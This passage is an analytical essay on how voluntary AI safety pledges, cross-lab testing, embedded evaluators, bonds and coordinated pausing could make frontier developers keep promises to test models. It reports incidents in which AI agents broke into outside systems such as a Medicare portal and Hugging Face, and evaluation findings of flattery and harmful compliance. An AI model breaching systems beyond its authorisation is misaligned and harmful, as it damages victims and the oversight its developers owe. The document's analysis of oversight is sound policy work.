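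The Seoul commitments came closest to a promise to hold back untested models. Sixteen companies agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes a statement by the British technology secretary that, in extreme cases, the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce the risks. Each company decides for itself what is sufficient, so an outsider who thinks a model is too dangerous can't easily show that its developer has broken the pledge.

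The agreements with CAISI bring in testers from outside the companies. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, made the first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining advanced models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). But a company that gives testers access has not necessarily agreed to wait for their results or to let its rivals see them.

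The White House Accord is one page long, and the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. Each signatory agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and to make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team must check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator must assess them independently, and a board committee must oversee the whole process.

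None of these four layers requires a company to delay a release until it has finished its tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single way of testing. The auditor's reports go to the audited company's board committee, which may help the directors learn what their staff are doing, but the other five signatories learn nothing from them. Such an audit could make a company less likely to skip a test by accident without raising d, the chance in the earlier tables that its rivals would find out if it skipped one on purpose.

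The accord's six signatories are to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. In these meetings, they can learn about each other's intentions in a way that separate pledges don't allow.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and the president described it as self-policing. The signatories acknowledge that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law, but in the meantime they commit to them whether or not anyone requires it. A company in a stag hunt might have preferred a conditional promise, such as "we will test as long as the others do", because that would protect it from being the only one to test. An unconditional promise is easier to sign and announce, but it is less believable from a company that would be badly hurt by being the only one to keep it.

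OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

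The authority would set standards for tests before release, for reporting safety incidents and for certifying outside auditors, according to reports that Stan summarises. Common standards would settle what counts as having tested a model. But the plan left open what powers the authority would have over a member that ignored its standards. The companies had first wanted federal oversight and gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. That history is mildly encouraging about their motives, since companies that wanted only the appearance of testing would have had little reason to ask for a federal overseer. (They may also have wanted one to restrain competitors, or to protect themselves from antitrust law.)

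The most recent pledge is the Paris call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them.

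The part about developers is much weaker. They commit to supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer whose existing practice is to allow no independent evaluation could argue that it has kept this promise. The developers' commitment to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, has fewer qualifications.

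The published copies differ on whether they include verification. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories recognise an urgent need for progress in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The corresponding sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not include verification. Canada posted its copy slightly before the French did, so it may have used an earlier draft. The difference does not affect any company's obligations, since the sentence only describes what the discussions had highlighted.

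None of the pledges that developers have signed so far sets a penalty for breaking it, so they are closer to public talk than to a charter. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris call, but that such statements fail without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

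### Promises that outsiders could check

The most careful study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It turned the 2023 commitments into detailed criteria and scored the 16 companies that had signed by then on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The average score there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

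The scores measure public disclosure, so they don't show that companies keep about half their promises. A company could do well by publishing an impressive account of mediocre tests, but would score zero if it tested its models thoroughly and told nobody. Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about security. The scores do show how little a rival could have learned from public documents. A developer that needs 87.5% confidence that another developer will test can't get it from these disclosures.

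Safety reports are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In August, *Time* reported that sixty British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google maintained it was honouring. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and didn't publish a report on it until August. In the meantime, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI.

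A late report doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests. Google may have finished testing before the release and been slow to write up the results. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 shows that, in practice, the company that builds a model also decides whether it qualifies for an exemption for less capable models.

In these cases, people noticed the missing reports within days, so d is close to 1 for this kind of violation, and a penalty of 2 would be enough to make joint testing stable in the second payoff table. The companies got bad publicity but kept selling their models. We don't know whether the publicity amounted to a penalty of 2, but it didn't stop xAI from releasing a model without a report three months after Google had been criticised for doing the same. If the penalty is close to zero, better detection won't help much.

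### Who has signed

The leading developers have not all signed the same documents. The table covers the original signatories of the 2023 and 2024 commitments and the developers listed for the two 2026 pledges.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
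| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu AI (China) | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No | No |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four pledges. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not sign the Paris call. If one untested model from a leading developer is enough to make shared testing fail, the Paris call can't achieve shared testing on its own, even if every signatory keeps its word. A group of two could still start shared testing, as with the secret handshake.

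Google and Meta's absence bears on Aumann's argument. If signing had no downside and bound nobody, nearly every company would sign every pledge. Some companies refused, so they must have seen a downside, and a signature can carry information when signing has a downside.

That information may not be about testing. Six weeks earlier, Google and Meta had agreed in the White House Accord to let outside auditors assess their controls. The Paris call adds oversight by national authorities and compliance with their standards, and the US government didn't sign it, as BetaKit notes. An American company might therefore have stayed out, even if it tests thoroughly, because it objected to foreign regulators or didn't want to embarrass the White House.

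Even the list of signatories is slightly uncertain. The Dutch copy names nine companies, while the Prime Minister of Canada lists ten, including Sakana AI, a Japanese developer missing from the Dutch copy. The Dutch copy also includes the governments of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which the Canadian list omits. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra governments but not the missing company. These discrepancies weaken the common knowledge that a public signing is meant to create. This matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are on both lists, than for a smaller developer whose rivals weren't sure whether it had joined.

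The largest gap is in Chinese participation. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, but neither list for the Paris call includes a Chinese company, and the Chinese government didn't sign the call. The White House Accord covers only American companies. However, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds that these have much in common with the Seoul commitments.

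American and Chinese developers have made similar promises, but mostly to different audiences. Even with nearly identical wording, two separate documents give a developer less reason to trust its rivals than one that all the companies have signed.

### How outsiders learned of failures

Without a verifier, rivals learn of skipped tests only if they come to light some other way. There is no public record of how often that happens. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents into other organisations' systems are indirect evidence, because developers had a similar temptation to keep quiet about them.

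On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach in September. The company apologised for the breach and its slow response, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Altman the company had taken too long.

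The break-in at Hugging Face came to light much faster, because the victim noticed. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The break-ins by Anthropic's models took longer to come to light. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed them on 30 July, though the earliest dated from April.

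| Incident | When it happened | Time until disclosure | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | About three months | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 3–5 days | Hugging Face |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Up to three or four months | Anthropic |

In two of the three cases, outsiders learned of the failure from the developer. In the third, Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, but OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out. Three cases are far too few for a reliable rate. They also exclude undisclosed incidents, so the true share of failures that outsiders discover themselves could be much lower than one in three.

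A skipped test is probably harder to discover than a break-in, because a break-in has a victim who may have records of it. Organisations sometimes fail to spot intruders even with their own computer logs, so a rival developer with no access is unlikely to do better at spotting a skipped test.

The length of the delay may matter less than whether the failure comes out at all. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 25% chance of discovery, where a developer needs a δ of 0.8 to be willing to test. At two releases a year, news that arrives after three months still comes before the next release, so the other developers can respond just as they would have if they had known immediately. Suppose instead that the news takes long enough for them to miss one release. A developer that skips a single test then has to weigh its gain of 2 against a loss that starts one release later, and it will test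 if

0.25δ² ≥ 1 − δ,

or δ ≥ 0.83. That is only slightly more demanding. Delay does much more damage if the lead itself is what counts. When only a few months separate the leading companies, a developer that hides a skipped test for three months may have got what it wanted by the time anyone finds out.

The Australian case also shows that a failure can have serious consequences even when no pledge contains a penalty. On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate mandatory standards for developers of the most advanced models and create a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include allowing independent evaluation and reporting incidents rapidly. Companies that didn't comply would face "significant penalties", but the government hadn't yet said how large they would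 be or when the rules would start.

These rules would apply to every frontier developer that operates in Australia, including those that had nothing to do with the break-in. One company's failure can therefore hurt its competitors, so developers have a reason to want their rivals to test. But this gives a developer little reason to do its own testing if its competitors will share the consequences of its failures.

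The earlier calculations treated the penalty, F, and the chance of discovery, d, as separate numbers. But when the developer is the main source of information, raising F may lower d, because a company that expects a heavier penalty may be less willing to report its own failures. Suppose half of all skipped tests come to light, mostly because companies report them, and the penalty is 4. The average penalty per skipped test is then 2, just enough to make joint testing stable in the second payoff table. If the penalty doubles to 8 and companies report so much less that only a quarter of skipped tests come to light, the average penalty is still 2, and outsiders learn about fewer failures.

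Lawmakers can avoid some of this by punishing silence more heavily than the original failure. The Australian review of the Medicare incident took a broadly similar approach. Piper Alderman reports that it recommended considering compulsory reporting within a fixed time and exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses. The government accepted the recommendations, but when it announced the new standards, it didn't say whether regulators could use a company's reports against it.

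## What can stand in for a verifier

A company that expects to suffer for skipping a test has little reason to report that it did. Its rivals need another way to find out, or an agreement that works even if they never do. Each of the arrangements below replaces part of what a verifier would do. They all still require someone to observe something, but often something easier to observe than a skipped test.

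| Arrangement | What it mainly changes | What someone must still observe |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals test each other's models | Chance of detection | How the model behaves, and whether the company releases the same model |
| Pledges that bind only if enough others sign | Beliefs | Who has signed |
| Small first steps | Beliefs | Whether the other side kept to the last step |
| Deposits that a cheat loses | Payoffs | Proof of a skipped test |
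| Penalties on every member after an accident | Payoffs | The accident |
| Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators | Chance of detection | What happens inside the company |
| Coordinated pausing | Payoffs | Whether each developer ran the tests, and whether it paused |

### Letting rivals test the model

In July 2026 Elon Musk proposed that leading AI companies get a week or two of early access to each other's models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, Musk also wanted the companies to discuss safety every few weeks, and the government to act only if a company failed to address a known problem. Six large companies already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that doesn't include Musk's company xAI, but they don't share unreleased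 models.

Under this proposal, developers test each other's models, so nobody has to find out whether a developer ran its own tests. A developer that skipped them would risk a competitor finding problems it had missed.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's public developer interface, with some of the external safety filters relaxed. They exchanged results before publishing them in August.

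Anthropic had an AI agent act out thousands of conversations with the models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's best models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

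OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to break their safeguards. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

Anthropic praised an OpenAI model and both companies published faults in their own models, which suggests that rivals can test each other fairly. But neither had much to gain by being unfair, because all the models were already on sale and a bad result couldn't delay a launch. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out.

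A rival that could delay a launch would have a reason to raise false alarms. Baliga and Morris's proof about one-sided talk implies that a warning alone carries no information if the rival wants the delay whether or not it has found a fault. A warning with a transcript is more useful because the developer can try to reproduce the fault. An "all clear" from such a rival is also fairly believable, because the rival would have preferred a delay.

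That changes if the two companies agree to go easy on each other. Suppose a warning costs the delayed company 2 and gains its rival 1, and one model in five has a serious fault that the rival is sure to find. Both companies do better if neither reports the other's faults. A company that breaks this deal gains 1 immediately but then loses an average of 0.2 on every later release, so it will keep the deal if

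0.2δ ≥ 1 − δ,

or δ ≥ 0.83. An agreement to test needs a δ of 0.91 if a skipped test has a 10% chance of coming to light. It may therefore be easier for two rivals to agree to overlook faults than to agree to test, because each notices immediately when the other raises a warning. Drawing the reviewer by lot from several companies would make such deals harder, as would publishing the transcripts.

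The released model may also differ from the one that rivals tested, because the company may train it further or change its filters after the review. Bowman and colleagues warn that many of their findings won't carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says that it gave outside testers both early versions of o3 and the final candidates for launch, which narrows the gap between the tested and released models. Rivals could also repeat some of their tests on the public version, but they would discover a switch only after the release.

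Another drawback of early access is that it shows rivals how capable the new model is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, teams cut more corners when they know how capable their rivals are.

### Pledges that bind only together

A developer that fears testing alone could sign a pledge that takes effect only if the others sign too. In the stag hunt with two developers, A gets 9 if both sign and keep their word. If B refuses to sign, A can skip testing and get 7, the same as if it had never signed, so A no longer needs to be 87.5% sure that B will sign before signing itself.

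The pledge can still fail because a developer that expects another to refuse gains nothing by signing, so it may not bother. One remedy is the dominant assurance contract, which the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 for public goods that people want but won't pay for individually. Under this contract, an organiser promises to pay everyone who signed if too few people sign.

Suppose the agreement takes effect only if all six developers sign, and the organiser pays each signatory 0.5 if anyone refuses. If the other five sign, a developer gets 9 by signing and 7 by refusing. If any of the other five refuses, it gets 7.5 by signing and 7 by refusing. Signing is better in both cases, so all six sign and the organiser pays nothing.

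A conditional pledge removes the fear of signing alone even with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A developer that refuses to sign can't get the payoff of 11 while the others test, because its refusal releases them from the pledge. But the pledge doesn't prevent hidden defection, since a developer can still get 11 by signing and then secretly skipping the tests.

A developer could make its commitment conditional on what other developers do, not on what they sign. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This protects Anthropic if others cheat, but it has no effect until somebody can verify a pause.

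Felstead contrasts the conditional pledge with a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs to pause some training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. That may be right, although some labs may not have wanted to pause anyway. A conditional pledge would have helped to distinguish these explanations, because a lab that refused to sign one couldn't have blamed its refusal on doubts about its rivals.

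### Raising the stakes slowly

Developers could also begin with an agreement that exposes them to only a small loss. In 1999 the economist Joel Watson showed that partners who each suspect the other may be a cheat can build trust by starting with low stakes and raising them gradually.

Suppose the developers face the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and always discover a skipped test. An impatient developer with a δ of 0.4 will cheat at some point, and the question is when. Compared with joint skipping, it gains 4 by skipping while its rival tests and 2 by testing too. If the stakes are s now and s′ at the next release, cheating now is at least as good as waiting one release when

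4s ≥ 2s + 0.4 × 4s′,

which simplifies to s′ ≤ 1.25s. If the stakes rise by less than 25% per release, the impatient developer cheats immediately and gives itself away while little is at stake. If they rise faster, it behaves well until cheating pays more.

If developers began at a tenth of the full level and raised the stakes by 25% with each release, they would need 11 more releases to reach full stakes. At two releases a year, that would take over five years, which may be too slow for this industry.

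The method can backfire when cheating is hard to detect. If only one skipped test in ten is discovered, most developers that cheat will get through the early stages, and their rivals will raise the stakes because of a good record that is little evidence of compliance. The early steps should therefore have results that both sides can see. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was a good first step because each company received the other's findings and could tell that the other had done the work.

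### Deposits and other costly signals

Developers could each deposit a bond with an outsider and lose it if they skip a test. The bond works like the charter's penalty, so it must be at least 2/d. A team could escape the penalties in cycling's voluntary charter by leaving, but a developer that leaves the agreement can't take its bond with it.

However, d is now the chance that somebody can prove the breach to whoever holds the bond. Suppose half of all skipped tests come to light, but only a fifth of those can be proved. The bond must then be 20 instead of 4, which is more than twice what a developer earns from a release when everyone tests. If a forfeited bond goes to the other members, they gain by making accusations, so it would be better to give it to a charity that has no part in the decision.

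A bond is one kind of costly signal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down, and describes four kinds. A company can bind itself with a public commitment, sink money into something like a testing facility, accept a cost that continues into the future, or take on a cost now that it can partly recover later.

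Breaking a public commitment to test harms a company only if people notice. Anthropic publicly withdrew its pledge to pause and was criticized for it, but a company that quietly skipped a test would avoid even that.

A testing facility costs a company money whether or not it is caught cheating. Building one reassures rivals only if a company that planned to skip tests would be less willing to do so. This is plausible because the facility is worth more to a company that uses it, though a rich company might build one for appearances. The facility may be more useful for speeding up tests than for reassuring rivals. If it reduced the gain from skipping tests while others run them from 2 to 1, the necessary penalty would fall by half, whatever the chance of detection.

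### Making everyone pay for an accident

In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström studied a similar problem in teams where everybody can see what the team produces but not how hard each member worked. If the members share the whole product among themselves, somebody always has a reason to slack. An outsider can solve this by taking money from the whole team when the product falls short.

Developers could agree that all of them will pay an outsider whenever any of their models causes a serious accident, so that nobody has to find out who skipped a test. In the earlier example with two developers, the chance of an accident was 5% if both tested and 20% if one skipped. Skipping alone gains 2, so a penalty of G deters it if 0.15G ≥ 2, or G ≥ 13.3. If both test, each loses an average of about 0.7 per release to the penalty, which leaves 8.3, still more than the 7 each would get if nobody tested.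 They also keep testing after an accident, unlike the members of a cartel that responds with a price war.

With six developers, the chance of an accident rises from 14.1% to 27.7% when one of them skips testing. To deter this, the penalty must be about 14.6, and honest developers then lose an average of about 2.1 per release. That leaves them with slightly less than 7, so they would do better without the agreement.

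If the public knows whose model caused the accident, penalising only that company is much cheaper. A penalty of about 13 is then enough, and it costs an honest developer only about 0.3 per release. Group penalties make more sense for harm that nobody can trace, such as a cyberattack by an unidentified model. They also give developers a reason to watch each other, but they give all of them a reason to conceal an accident.

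### Employees who speak up

Some employees know whether their company ran its tests, but they can be too afraid to speak up. In the earlier example of a hundred employees who might each reveal a skipped test, halving each one's chance of speaking up lowers the chance of discovery from 63% to 39%. The δ needed to sustain an agreement to test then rises from 0.61 to 0.72.

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account that OpenAI dismissed him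 over how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details or anything in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was access to an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI says all three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, in a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. METR declined to comment. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence,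 so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

The effect on detection depends more on what the remaining employees believe than on which account is true. If they think the researchers lost their jobs for talking to evaluators, they will talk to evaluators less, even if that belief is wrong. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, and doing so would help under either account.

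OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. This is Aumann's argument about promises, applied to a press statement. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI would have to prove its sincerity with signals that required it to give something up.

### Evaluators inside the company

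On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements under which staff from four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would work inside the company. In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the agreements fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

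Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so rivals can't learn anything about a model from its report before the model launches. Transluce will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

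Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). These rights are valuable because they prevent a company from refusing access in secret.

To see how much publication matters, suppose evaluators notice 80% of skipped tests. If they can tell rivals about every skipped test they notice, an agreement to test needs a δ of at least 0.56. If they can tell rivals about only a quarter of them, d, the chance that rivals learn of a skipped test, falls to 20%, and the minimum δ rises to 0.83.

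Even that depends on the evaluators looking for skipped tests. The first assessments at OpenAI focus on how models behave during training and internal use, and on whether the company's safeguards would catch bad behaviour. That work is arguably more important for safety, but it won't show whether OpenAI completed a set of tests agreed with Google.

Access also has to last long enough to be useful. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one researcher described as often wrong or overconfident. A rival with a week or two of early access might have the same difficulty.

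METR has come closest to acting as a common verifier. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the developer used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and a public one. The developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so they had some control over what their rivals learned.

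Funding can also weaken an evaluator. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments but does accept access and free use of the models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 but has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Anthropic chose to pay Accenture directly for embedded evaluators but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC (2026) whether an auditor that published an unfavourable report would lose business.

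A common fund would remove some of this pressure, because no single company could cut off an evaluator that had embarrassed it. Fathom, a policy non-profit, goes further and wants governments to license the evaluators. California's governor signed two bills on such organisations in September, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Pausing together

Alaga and Schuett's plan for coordinated pausing is meant to reduce what a developer loses by admitting that its model has failed a test. When a model shows a dangerous capability, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds. A developer that pauses alone may get a payoff of 0, but if its rivals pause too, it doesn't fall behind them by being honest.

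A developer can also sometimes gain by exaggerating a test failure. A company that is far behind might report a doubtful failure in order to slow the leaders, since it would lose little by pausing its own unfinished model. The developers would need to agree in advance on what counts as a failure and which models count as similar.

Developers could each pause voluntarily after a failed test, under public pressure, or they could sign a formal agreement to pause. They could also all hire the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses, or the law could require them to pause. Only the last two arrangements provide a way to deal with a developer that skips the tests and so has no failure to report. But both depend on a verifier, because the shared auditor is one and a law would need a regulator to do the same job.

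### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law makes the stronger versions risky. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a formal pausing agreement could be one of these. A common auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. An agreement to delay every release until the tests are done might raise the same question.

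Courts may not accept safety as a defense. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

The features that would make a pausing agreement work also make it easier to challenge in court. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties are all evidence that the competitors made an agreement, and bonds and group penalties presumably would be too. A company that hires its own embedded evaluators faces less legal risk because it isn't making an agreement with its rivals.

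Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models in 2025 because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators. Existing antitrust protections cover only part of what developers might want to do. One law keeps joint research from being automatically ruled illegal but excludes agreements that restrict output, and another lets companies share information about cyber threats.

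Companies disagree about whether they need a waiver to discuss safety with each other. Amodei asked for a narrow one covering some of these conversations, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company could talk to Anthropic and Google about safety without one. Both may be right, because talking about safety is much less risky than agreeing to delay a product.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is suspicious of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy. His suspicion has some support within the industry. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a small group of companies write the rules behind an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust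 exemptions*.

Ferguson may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. In December 2024, when he was still an ordinary commissioner, he voted against the decision by the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to withdraw their guidelines on which collaborations between competitors were likely to be lawful. New guidelines could explain how far developers may go in testing each other's models, but they couldn't guarantee that a court would accept an agreement to hold those models back.
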